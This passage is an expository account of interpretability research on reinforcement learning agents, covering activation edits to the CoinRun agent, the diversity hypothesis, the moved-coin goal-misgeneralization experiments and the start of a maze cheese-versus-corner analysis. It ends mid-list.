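so the edited layer treats ordinary activations exactly as the original layer would treat activations with the buzzsaw direction removed.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with two channels. Let $v = (2, 1)$, so that $|v|^2 = 5$ and

$$P = \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the activations are $a = (5, 0)$. Then $v \cdot a = 10$, so the edit subtracts $2v = (4, 2)$ and leaves $Pa = (1, -2)$. Before the edit, a unit in the next layer whose two weights are both 1 receives a total of 5. The edit changes its weights to $P(1,1)^{\mathsf T} = (-0.2,\ 0.4)$, and its total becomes $-0.2 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 0 = -1$. Applying the old weights to the projected activations gives the same total, $1 - 2 = -1$.

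This example also shows how an edit could do unintended damage. The second channel's activation was zero, but the next layer now responds as though it were −2, and that layer could never have received a negative value in training. With $v = (1, 0)$, $P$ avoids this problem because it sets the first channel to zero and leaves the second unchanged. The CoinRun directions were close to single-channel directions like this one, so each edit mainly affects 800 of the next layer's 25,600 convolutional weights. Each edit changes both the policy and the value estimate.

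### Results on 10,000 levels

Hilton and colleagues removed the buzzsaw direction from one copy of the agent and the direction for enemies moving left from another. They ran each copy on 10,000 levels and recorded what the character hit whenever it failed. They also ran the original agent on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws that still killed the character. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause.

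| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy direction | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit had the effect expected from the label. Deaths by saw rose from 37 levels to 1,276, an increase of about 34 times, while deaths from other causes stayed the same or fell slightly. The small falls could be due to chance, or to the fact that a character killed by a saw can't meet an enemy later in the level.

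The enemy edit was less precise. Deaths to left-moving enemies rose from 16 levels to 469, but deaths to right-moving enemies also rose, from 12 to 97. This eightfold rise is much too large to be chance, although Hilton and colleagues report no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. They do note that enemies can change direction. An agent that fails to respond to an approaching enemy may collide with it just after it turns around, and that death would count as one caused by a right-moving enemy. The channel may instead contribute to detecting enemies in general. The death counts fit both explanations, and testing the agent in a version of the game where enemies never turn would help decide between them.

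The run with invisible saws shows how far the buzzsaw edit fell short. Even with no visual sign of the saws, the agent died on them in only 32.20 percent of levels, presumably because some levels have few saws in the way and some jumps clear them by accident. That figure, and not 100 percent, is the death rate to expect from complete blindness. The edit therefore achieved

$$\frac{12.76 - 0.37}{32.20 - 0.37} \approx 0.39$$

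or about 39 percent of the full effect. This is a ratio of death rates, so it doesn't mean that the agent missed 39 percent of the saws it came to. A level with several saws offers several chances to die, and the death rate need not rise in proportion to the number missed.

Hilton and colleagues tried repeating the edit to remove what remained. They couldn't get past about 50 percent on this measure without harming the agent's other abilities, and concluded that the network has other ways of detecting saws. Because no information can bypass layer 2b, the remaining signal must travel through that layer's other channels. The channel behind the direction labeled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" may carry some of it. If so, removing that channel would probably also impair the agent's landings, which would fit the harm they observed.

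The edited agent dodged many buzzsaws even with its buzzsaw channel disconnected. Someone who had examined only that channel, and found that it didn't respond to saws on a new kind of level, might have wrongly predicted that the agent would run into every one. A label can correctly describe what a channel detects and still be a poor guide to what the agent will do without it.

Hilton and colleagues argue that the editing succeeded only because of their earlier analysis, and that its success therefore supports the analysis. The result is better evidence than a heat map, because they chose the direction by its label, predicted which deaths would increase, and were largely right. But a cruder search could have found the same channels. A researcher could disconnect each of the 32 channels in turn, run every resulting agent on 10,000 levels, and identify the buzzsaw channel from the death counts,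 without example images or attributions. With a maximum of 1,000 steps per level, this would take at most 320 million steps, less than a sixth of the agent's training.

Both edits made the agent worse, as Hilton and colleagues acknowledge. They list as an open question whether editing can improve an agent. The edits also yielded no predictions about how the unedited agent would behave on unfamiliar levels, because every test level came from the usual generator and only the network, or the visibility of the saws, had changed.

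### What hiding objects reveals

The run with invisible saws is itself a behavioral test. A tester who hid the saws would have learned, without examining the network's internals, that the agent relies on seeing them and how often it dies when it can't. Hiding the enemies would give similar figures for those hazards, and making each saw vanish for a few frames at a time would do so for the covered saw that caused one of the published failures. These figures are more useful than the edit for predicting how the agent will fare when saws are hard to see. They cannot show which channel carries the signal, or that several do, because hiding an object removes its signal from every channel at once.

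Hiding a hazard also has a practical advantage over the methods behind most saliency maps, which blur or gray out part of the image. Atrey and colleagues point out that such changes produce images the game could never generate, so the network's output on them may mean little. A frame with a hidden saw looks much like an ordinary frame from a level with no saw there.

An agent should watch for buzzsaws, so dying on invisible ones doesn't show that its strategy is mistaken. Hiding an object tells us more when a good player could do without it, like the opponent's paddle in Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents that choose actions with a decision tree, using named objects and the distances between them. The tree for Pong showed that the agent positioned its paddle mainly by the height of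 the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball, and their heights were 99.6 percent correlated.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. Their agent fell to the level of random play, and so did ordinary deep networks trained on the same game, even though importance maps for those networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles. When the researchers removed the opponent from the agent's list of objects, the agent learned to play well whether the opponent was visible or hidden. In this case, inspecting the agent suggested which test to run and led to a repair. But the researchers could read the agent's reasoning because they had built it from named objects and a decision tree, which the CoinRun network does not have.

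For ordinary networks, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, argue that altering the game is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly. They created more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games by changing values in the games' memory, for example to stop all the traffic in a road-crossing game. Most make the game easier, so a lower score on those can't be due to added difficulty. Human players, tested as a check, scored higher on 13 of 15 altered games. Agents trained with IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary deep agents compared, lost more than half their performance on 10 of the same 15.

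This kind of testing finds failures without explaining them, and hiding an object may not distinguish one goal from another. Hilton and colleagues blinded their agent to two hazards but not to coins, and a tester could have hidden the coin as easily as the saws. But if the agent had still run to the end of the level, that would have shown only that it can get there without seeing a coin, and it already has to run without seeing one for much of every level.

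## Whether readable features show that an agent will handle new levels

Hilton and colleagues could blind the CoinRun agent to saws only because they could recognize what one of its channels detected. They call such features interpretable, and they found them only in agents trained on many random levels. If that pattern is reliable, a researcher might infer that an agent whose features no one can interpret has probably not learned to handle new levels, without having to test it on any.

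### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training levels are diverse enough. The diversity has to be at the same level of abstraction as the features. Colors and textures are at a low level of abstraction, whole objects are at a middle one, and the rules for how objects move and interact are at a high one.

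Their reason for the "only if" half is that a person can make sense of a feature only when it is fairly general, such as one that responds to saws wherever they appear. An agent that keeps seeing the same few levels gains nothing from general features, because it can do just as well by memorizing that a certain piece of background means it is time to jump.

They treat the "if" half, that diversity produces readable features, as less strict. Diversity can't guarantee readable features, because training doesn't push a network to develop a feature for something irrelevant to its task, however much that thing varies. They still expect the "if" half to hold very often in practice, because they think a lack of diversity is usually what keeps a network from generalizing.

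Hilton and colleagues proposed the hypothesis to explain where in the network they had found readable features. CoinRun's generator varies the layout of each level, and the readable layer, 2b, detects the objects that make up the layout. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to consist mostly of memorized color configurations for picking these out. The game's dynamics follow a few simple rules that never change, and the later layers seemed to contain mixtures of object combinations that were hard to decipher. These observations fit the hypothesis but don't test it, because Hilton and colleagues already had them when they devised it.

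The failure of Hilton and colleagues' synthetic images fits the hypothesis less well. Retraining on randomly generated artwork should have supplied the missing low-level diversity, but it did not make the images clearer. They suggest that diversity may have to be judged against what the task requires. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because whenever features are unreadable after varied training, a defender can say the variation was the wrong kind. Hilton and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can predict how much diversity is needed.

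### Agents trained on 100 to 100,000 levels

To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents at each of seven training-set sizes and ran every agent on 10,000 unseen levels. Two researchers, who were not told how many levels an agent had trained on, scored eight features per agent. The scorers judged whether a feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. Background scenery, for example, should have no effect. The table averages the two agents' completion rates and the four readability scores at each size.

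| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4% and 53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6% and 23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10% and 21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70% and 96% |

Over the whole range, readability and performance on unseen levels clearly rise together. The agents trained on 100 levels were also recognizably overfitted. Hilton and colleagues show one whose value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps remained. The features behind that estimate focused on irrelevant background objects.

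The two measures don't rise at the same rate, however. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, completion of unseen levels rose by 11 percentage points while readability did not rise. Agents trained on 3,000 levels completed about 90 percent of unseen levels, although the researchers could make sense of only about 35 percent of their features. Anyone judging these agents by their features would have badly underrated them. Between 3,000 and 10,000 training levels, readability nearly doubled, while the failure rate on unseen levels fell from about 10 percent to about 2.5 percent.

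Hilton and colleagues admit several flaws. The scoring was subjective and noisy. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher's score was 52.5 percent and the other's was 8.75 percent. Without the higher score, the average for that row would be 9 percent instead of 20. The blinding was imperfect, because a smooth value estimate reveals that an agent was trained on few levels. They also stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which made them more likely to find one. They call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

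The scoring rule may also have created part of the correlation. The researchers marked features down for attaching value to background scenery, but a network that does this has overfitted almost by definition. Some of the features they scored as unreadable were therefore readable evidence of overfitting.

### Readability as a warning sign

Every agent in the experiment completed more than 99.3 percent of its training levels, and the agents trained on only 100 levels had the highest completion rates. Training performance therefore did not indicate which agents would do poorly on new levels. The features were more informative, since someone who distrusted every agent with mostly unreadable features would have been right about the six agents trained on 1,000 levels or fewer.

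But running the agents on unseen levels gives the same warning faster and more precisely. If an agent completes a share $p$ of $N$ randomly chosen levels, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

which is 0.3 percentage points for $p = 0.9$ and $N = 10{,}000$. Even 100 unseen levels would give a standard error of about 5 points for the weakest agents, which is enough to tell 63 percent from 90. The two researchers' scores for a single agent differed by as much as 44 points. CoinRun can supply any number of unseen levels. A developer with only a fixed collection of levels could hold some of them back from training.

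Readability might be more useful where trying an agent in new situations is expensive or dangerous, but someone would first have to establish what a given score means there. In CoinRun, a score of 35 percent corresponded to 90 percent completion, and the experiment doesn't show what it would correspond to in another game. A smoothly rising value estimate is also a sign of memorization, and it is easier to check because anyone can plot it without examining features.

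### Later evidence about diversity

In 2020, a reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, found the hypothesis plausible. The reviewer connected it to shortcut learning, in which a network solves a task using an easy pattern and so never needs robust features. The reviewer cited as evidence that image classifiers trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to their input tend to have more interpretable features and to generalize better. The reviewer also said that the main obstacle to testing the idea elsewhere is measuring what "more interpretable" means.

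Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people could understand individual units in image classifiers. They showed crowd workers images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then asked which of two further images activated it more. More than 1,900 people judged 767 randomly chosen units from nine networks. With real example images, participants scored around 80 percent for every network, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

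Networks trained on 400 million images were no more readable than networks trained on about a million. Classification accuracy ranged from roughly 60 to 85 percent with no matching change in readability, and the most recent designs were less readable than one almost a decade old. The adversarially trained network had an advantage, but mainly when workers saw synthetic images, which helped them much less than real ones. These results count against using readability to rank networks that are all fairly competent. They don't refute the diversity hypothesis, because a larger dataset isn't necessarily more diverse, and a million photographs may already be diverse enough. The CoinRun scores had also leveled off by 30,000 levels.

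Other researchers have separated diversity from quantity. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers to name two properties of a picture, such as an object's shape and color, and varied how many of the possible combinations appeared in training. They then tested the classifiers on the missing combinations, and found three stages:

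- With less than a tenth of the combinations, the networks did no better than chance on new ones, and their internal features barely distinguished the properties.
- With between a quarter and three quarters, a simple readout trained on examples of every combination could recover both properties perfectly from the features. The networks themselves got only 60 to 80 percent of new combinations right.
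- With more than three quarters, the features became additive, meaning that the activations for a red square were close to a "red" part plus a "square" part. Accuracy on new combinations passed 90 percent on most of the datasets.

This supports the idea that diversity shapes features, and it uses measurements instead of subjective scores. The middle stage also shows the risk of relying on readable features, because the networks failed on a fifth or more of the new combinations even though a researcher could extract all the information from them. By contrast, the CoinRun agents trained on 3,000 levels performed well with features that people mostly couldn't read.

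The closest later test of the hypothesis used small language models. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), Li and Webb gave networks a short pattern of arbitrary tokens, either ABA or ABB, and had them complete a second pattern by the same rule. To test whether a network represented the rule itself, they averaged the activations for each rule, swapped one average for the other in the middle of a run, and counted how often the answer flipped to the other rule's answer. This flip rate was near zero with 200 training examples and reached 100 percent with 100,000. With two million examples, it was zero for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and close to 100 percent for 500 or more.

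Networks trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens answered new sequences correctly but had a flip rate of only 5 percent. Again, the networks performed well before they developed the feature that researchers hoped to find. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate to 95 percent. Training far longer eventually did the same, so diversity is not the only thing that matters. The flip rate for small vocabularies rose sharply well after accuracy had leveled off. Network design mattered less, since even a plain network without the attention mechanism of language models reached 100 percent.

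### Cues that always occur together

The unseen levels in the experiment also had the coin at the far right, so completing them doesn't show which goal an agent pursues. An example that Hilton and colleagues give to explain the odd signs of some attributions shows why more levels of this kind would not help. Every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, and let the network add $\alpha$ for the coin and $\beta$ for the wall. Training requires only that

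$$\alpha + \beta = 2$$

The network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add 0 for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three versions would give a total of 2 on every level the generator can produce, but they would give different totals for a coin with no wall beside it. Another 100,000 levels from the generator would not distinguish between them, because every level gives the same equation. The same reasoning applies to the policy's preference for moving right.

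Uselis and colleagues ran essentially this experiment with pictures. They used three values of each property and let each value appear in only one combination, as if every square were red and every circle blue. Quadrupling the number of training images barely helped, and accuracy on new combinations stayed 60 to 80 percent below accuracy on familiar ones. They also proved that if a network's features are perfectly additive and the parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to learn a classifier that correctly classifies all the other combinations. CoinRun provides only one combination, with the coin at the end of the level.

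A different kind of diversity can sometimes make up for this. Li and Webb also trained networks on data in which every token always played the same role, A or B, so that memorizing the roles worked as well as learning the rule. All of these networks scored almost perfectly on ordinary test data. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but networks with a much larger vocabulary still answered correctly, probably because memorizing thousands of roles is harder than learning one rule. Adding more layouts to CoinRun would not help in this way, because running to the right is equally easy to learn however many layouts there are.

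So a general readability score can't show which goal an agent has, but a specific feature might. *200 COP in MI*, the reinforcement learning installment of the series *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (around the end of 2022), still listed predicting misgeneralization in CoinRun from the network's internals as an open problem. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also describes detecting generalization failures as a significant challenge for current methods.

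The best evidence that readable features can show how a network will handle new inputs comes from networks much simpler than game-playing agents. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses. A network could classify every training string correctly either by checking that the parentheses were properly nested or just by checking that equal numbers opened and closed. All the networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on ordinary strings. But when a string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, some networks followed the nesting rule, some followed the counting rule, and a few used only the first symbol.

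The researchers then examined the networks' attention, which controls how much each position in a string contributes to the answer, using only ordinary strings. In some networks, part of the attention distinguished positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones from other positions. These networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. The attention measurements also predicted which rule networks left out of the analysis would follow.

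When the researchers edited the attention so that every position counted equally, some networks with the predictive pattern got worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected. Others, with an equally predictive variant of the pattern, got better at it. The variant was a reliable sign of the rule even though it interfered with applying it. A researcher who required an edit to confirm every feature would have discarded a good predictor.

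*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses only features shown to cause a language model's correct answers on ordinary inputs. Its method predicts an error when the model does not use the same mechanism on an unfamiliar input. The method can only be applied to unfamiliar inputs that somebody has already thought of.

Li and colleagues also needed unfamiliar inputs. They knew which two rules to look for, and they established what the attention pattern meant by testing a large population of networks on the new strings. Applying their method to CoinRun would mean training many agents, some that pursue the coin and some that run to the end, and sorting them by how they behave when the coin is moved. A researcher would have to do this before looking for a feature that distinguishes the two groups on ordinary levels.

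## The ignored coin, which the feature analysis did not predict

In 2021, Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere in the CoinRun level, and their agents ran past it, as did the network that Hilton and colleagues had analyzed in 2020. The 2020 analysis had made it easy to conclude that the agent had learned to go after coins, because one of the four main directions shown responded to coins, and a coin in view usually raised the value estimate.

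### The moved-coin experiment

The 2021 team wanted real examples of goal misgeneralization, which until then had been mostly theoretical. They moved the coin to produce the failure, so they evidently thought it likely. They reasoned from the training levels and from "move right" being a simple rule to learn, and did not use the features that Hilton and colleagues had found.

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version of CoinRun for 200 million time steps. The coin, worth a reward of 10, was always at the right-hand end next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged hazards competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end. This behavior was the same across ten random seeds.

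The check on the 2020 network appears only in a footnote to the 2021 write-up, without a count of levels. It matters because the two teams' agents differed in network design and length of training (the 2020 agent had trained ten times as long), so the failure might otherwise have been peculiar to the newer agents. The check shows that the network whose coin detector Hilton and colleagues displayed also runs past coins.

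An agent that runs to the end of a level will touch many misplaced coins by accident, so a count of coins collected means little without a comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 moved-coin levels. A rule that picked randomly among three rightward moves got it 55.50 percent of the time. The 3.6-point gap is too large to be chance in a sample of that size, but it may have nothing to do with the coin. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent may just be better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

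A fairer comparison uses the same agent and makes the coin invisible. Shah and colleagues did this in an independent replication with ten seeds and 1,000 test episodes, and the agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Their agent had a memory, was trained with a different algorithm, and drew its training levels from a pool of almost 100 million, so neither a lack of memory nor a shortage of levels explains the failure. Langosco and colleagues found in a similar comparison that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have. The coin may therefore have slightly attracted some agents, though far too little to make them seek it out.

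### The coin and the wall

Hilton and colleagues came close to identifying the problem in 2020. While trying to explain why some attributions had the wrong sign, they mentioned correlations in how levels are generated, such as "both coins and long walls appearing at the end of every level". In their toy example, a network can split a rise of 2 percentage points between the coin and the wall in any way that adds up to the right total.

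The table shows what different splits imply for a level that contains one object without the other. The first two rows show the splits that Hilton and colleagues mention, and the last row assigns all the credit to the wall.

| Credit for coin and wall | Change with both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 and −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 and +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

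With the second split, the network would assign a higher value to a coin in the middle of a level than to an ordinary ending, and a bare wall would lower the value it assigns. With the third, a coin in the middle would make no difference.

Hilton and colleagues offered this as their best guess about a puzzle in the attributions, with numbers invented for illustration. It was a useful clue because it named the two objects that a tester should separate, the coin and the wall. It was not a forecast, because they did not say which split their network had learned or what the agent would do if the two objects were in different places. A forecast would have needed an estimate of the split and some reason to think that the policy followed it.

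The coin's share of the value estimate is hard to separate from the wall's, because the later layers do more than add their inputs and the coin detector may itself depend on the wall. If the estimate were a simple sum, integrated gradients applied to one ordinary frame from the end of a level would attribute +1 or +3 to the coin and the rest to the wall. In one of the two hallucinations that Hilton and colleagues reported, the background shape that set off the coin detector was next to a wall, which hints that the detector depends on walls. A single frame is weak evidence, but it would have been a good reason to look at coins with no wall nearby.

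When Hilton and colleagues factorized the activations into 16 directions, one corresponded to a long left-facing wall. The four features they displayed from the value attributions included the coin but not the wall, so anyone who took those four as a list of what the agent cared about would have wrongly picked the coin over the wall.

### The same tools on moved-coin levels

After seeing the failure, Koch, Langosco and colleagues went back to the 2020 tools to find out whether only the policy ignored the coin or the value function did too. They computed value attributions on moved-coin levels and found that the coin generally no longer had positive attribution. They also repeated the feature analysis on frames from those levels. Several of the resulting features had many coins in their example images, but mixed with buzzsaws or colored ground. None seemed to detect coins regardless of context.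 The team called these results somewhat inconclusive.

Plotting the value estimate over one complete episode on a moved-coin level was simpler and gave a clearer answer. The estimate may have risen a little in response to the coin, but it rose far more when the character was about to reach the right-hand wall.

Hilton replied in a comment that he had no doubt the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he had several cautions about the reanalysis. First, the published network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which has no speed squares in the corner. The levels therefore differed more from the network's training levels than the team had realized. This could affect the coin result directly, because the coin direction in the 2020 network also responded to a white speed square. Someone could separate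 the effect of moving the coin from the effect of changing the game version by using the network that Hilton and colleagues had published for the Procgen version.

Hilton also pointed out that the team had used the moved-coin levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. If the coin channel still contributed to the value estimate, but more weakly, it might have dropped out of the chosen set and looked as if it had vanished. Choosing the directions on ordinary levels and measuring their attributions on moved-coin levels would avoid this.

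Hilton's remaining question was where in the network the change had happened. An attribution is an activation times an average slope, so it can shrink because either one does. Suppose a coin at the end of a level produces an activation of 2 with an average slope of 0.01, giving an attribution of 0.02, while a misplaced coin gets an attribution of only 0.005. The activation might have fallen to 0.5 with the slope unchanged, which would mean that the lower layers had partly failed to detect the coin. Or the activation might still be 2 and the slope 0.0025, which would mean that the network detected the coin as well as before but the upper layers made less use of it. Hilton expected a mixture of the two. Recording the activations alongside the attributions would show how much each contributed. This matters for repair because a network that can't detect a misplaced coin needs different training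 from one that detects it but doesn't act on it.

Langosco and colleagues measured the value estimate directly. They compared the network's average value output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin visible. The average was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This split is close to the third row of the toy example's table. The result doesn't show that the 2020 network had the same split, since that was a different network trained on a different version of the game.

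The paper also includes heat maps of the value function, made from its gradient with respect to the pixels, but these were much less informative. The signs were hard to interpret, and buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value, so Langosco and colleagues considered only the size of the attribution. From the maps alone, the end wall seemed to matter more than the coin, but they could not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat. Comparing images with and without a coin was a better test of whether the coin mattered than either team's attributions.

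### Why the value function need not describe the policy

Even if the 2020 attributions were entirely right about the value function, the agent could still run past the coin. The value function estimates how good the present situation is, but the choice of action depends on how the available actions compare. Suppose moving right has a 95 percent chance of success and moving left 90 percent, and a coin anywhere on the screen raises both by 2 points. The situation has improved, but moving right is still better by 5 points. On CoinRun's training levels the coin was always ahead, so going right was nearly always sensible whether or not a coin was in view. Using the coin would therefore have done little to improve the policy, even if it could improve the value estimate by indicating how near the end was.

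Once the character has run past a misplaced coin, the coin is in the left half of the image, where it never appeared during training. For the character to turn back, the network would have to respond to a coin in a place where detecting one had never been useful.

Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic in their agent disagreed. They built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. The value estimate was highest when the character was touching the wall from the left, so a policy that sought high values would have stayed there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right. They conclude that the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, that the actor had learned to move right, and that neither had learned the coin as a goal. The space beyond the wall never occurred in training,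 so both outputs were extrapolations there, and they differed. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from a perfect reading of its value function would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

Disagreements like this are unsurprising when an agent's actor and critic share most of a network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, notes that the two may prefer different features, and that a shared network can become good at predicting value but poor for improving the policy. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the difference by giving the actor and the critic separate networks and training them with PPO on Procgen games. Compared with a shared network, the critic's features carried 35 percent more information about which training level the agent was in,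 and the actor's carried 20 percent less. The action the agent had just taken was also easier to identify from the actor's features than from the shared ones, and harder to identify from the critic's. But the actor's and critic's features both carried more information about value than the shared features did, so an actor does not simply discard whatever the critic uses.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) later looked for signs of the coin near the network's policy output. They let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next move whenever it seemed to be in an unfamiliar situation. When they used the uncertainty of its action probabilities as the signal, the agent mostly asked for help after it had reached the right-hand wall, when it had already missed the coin. They also trained an anomaly detector on the activations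 of the second-to-last layer. The detector triggered requests throughout the level, but these had no apparent connection with the misplaced coin, and the agent did about as well when it asked at random.

To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on moved-coin levels to decide when to call the expert. The helper given the game image called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The helper given only the agent's late activations called 6.1 percent of the time with a coin present and 13.4 percent without one, mostly near ledges. They infer that these activations do not represent the coin.

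That inference is a little too strong. Many of the coins were on ledges, so asking near ledges was a good strategy even for a helper that had some faint information about coins. Training a simple readout to detect whether a coin is in view would be a more direct test. The result is also compatible with a working coin detector in an early layer, because later layers can drop information that the policy doesn't need. But the result fits the rest of the evidence, and it suggests that the coin channel in layer 2b may have had little effect on the agent's choice of action.

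### Whether the tools failed or nobody asked

The 2020 analysis was unusually careful and found a coin detector with positive value attribution, but the agent turned out not to pursue coins. This can be read as a failure of interpretability, or as a result of nobody having asked whether the agent would pursue them. Hilton and colleagues set out to find what the network detected and how that affected its value estimate. They made no claim about what the agent would do with a misplaced coin, and every level in their published tests had its coin at the far right.

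The second reading correctly explains why there was no forecast, but it overrates the tools if it implies that they would have produced a good one. When Koch, Langosco and colleagues asked the question, already knowing the answer, the attributions and features gave them an unclear picture of the value function and no direct evidence about the policy. The method also allows attributing the score of each action, which would have been more relevant. But even that would have divided the credit on frames where the coin and the wall were together, and the question was about frames where they were apart.

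There is also a mathematical reason for caution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied attribution methods that, like integrated gradients, are both complete and linear. A method is linear in their sense if, when an output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function. They proved that for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, such methods can be no better than guessing for predicting how the output would respond to a change in an input.

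A function of one input shows how this can happen. Let $f(x) = x$, and let $g$ climb from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then fall back to 1 at $x = 1$. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the input a credit of 1 in both cases, because

$$f(1) - f(0) = g(1) - g(0) = 1$$

Yet a slight increase in $x$ from 1 raises $f$ and, if $g$ keeps falling, lowers $g$. A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing a feature will increase the output. The theorem concerns the worst case over a large class of models, so attributions may still be informative about a particular network, but they can't be trusted on such questions without a check.

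Bilodeau and colleagues recommend checking by changing the input and running the model again, many times if necessary. This would have been easy for CoinRun in 2020. Someone could have taken ordinary frames from the ends of levels, painted out the coin, and recorded the value estimate and the action probabilities. If neither changed much, there would have been good reason to predict that the agent would run past a coin placed elsewhere. This test would have required no feature analysis, only the suspicion that the coin and the wall might not count equally, and the 2020 paper's remark about correlated objects had already given reason for that suspicion. Moving the coin and watching the agent, however, would have taken hardly any more work.

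## Predicting from behavior whether the maze agent goes to the cheese or the corner

CoinRun agents generally ran past a misplaced coin. The maze agent is less consistent. It reaches misplaced cheese in some mazes and heads for the top-right corner in others. Turner's team tried to predict the outcome in a given maze from behavior alone, by running the agent in thousands of mazes and looking for maze features associated with each outcome.

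### Fifteen agents with different training regions

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks that differed in where the cheese could appear during training. For network $n$ (1 to 15), the cheese was on a random open square within the top-right $n \times n$ squares. Each network trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, according to Mini and colleagues. In the test mazes, the cheese could be anywhere.

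With $n = 1$, reaching the corner and reaching the cheese earned the same reward, as reaching the end and reaching the coin did in CoinRun. With $n = 5$, a mouse that went to the corner square and stopped there would have missed the cheese in most of the larger training mazes, so this network had to learn to find cheese at least within the 5-by-5 region. But it could earn full reward in training either by looking for cheese from the start or by going to the region first and looking for cheese there.

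Mini and colleagues mainly studied the $n = 5$ network, which Langosco and colleagues had already seen go to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Later findings about the network's internals therefore could not count as forecasts of the corner-seeking. Too little training does not explain this behavior, since the network reached the cheese in nearly every training episode. A team member who trained new networks of the same design saw similar behavior.

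The size of the training region strongly affects whether the agent goes to the cheese. The $n = 1$ and $n = 2$ networks never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 squares. The $n = 15$ network nearly always reached the cheese, although Turner found a few videos in which it did not.

### Fitting a model to 5,239 runs

The team first watched videos of the agent and got the impression that the mouse takes the cheese more often when the cheese is nearby, and when the mouse or the cheese is close to the top-right corner. The effects looked gradual, and both straight-line distance and the number of steps along the path seemed to matter.

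Testing these impressions required mazes in which the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner. Because the mazes have no loops, the paths from the start to the cheese and to the corner are the same until they split at one square, called the decision square. If the cheese is on the path to the corner, there is no decision square, and a mouse heading for the corner reaches the cheese along the way.

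The team drew 10,000 random mazes and ran the agent once in each. They discarded mazes that had no decision square or had cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 squares, where the agent had learned to find it. That left 5,239 runs. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so a useful model has to beat the 71.4 percent accuracy of always predicting "cheese".

They tried 11 candidate predictors. Ten were distances, measured both in a straight line and in steps, between five pairs of places:

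- the cheese and the decision square
- the cheese and the top-right square
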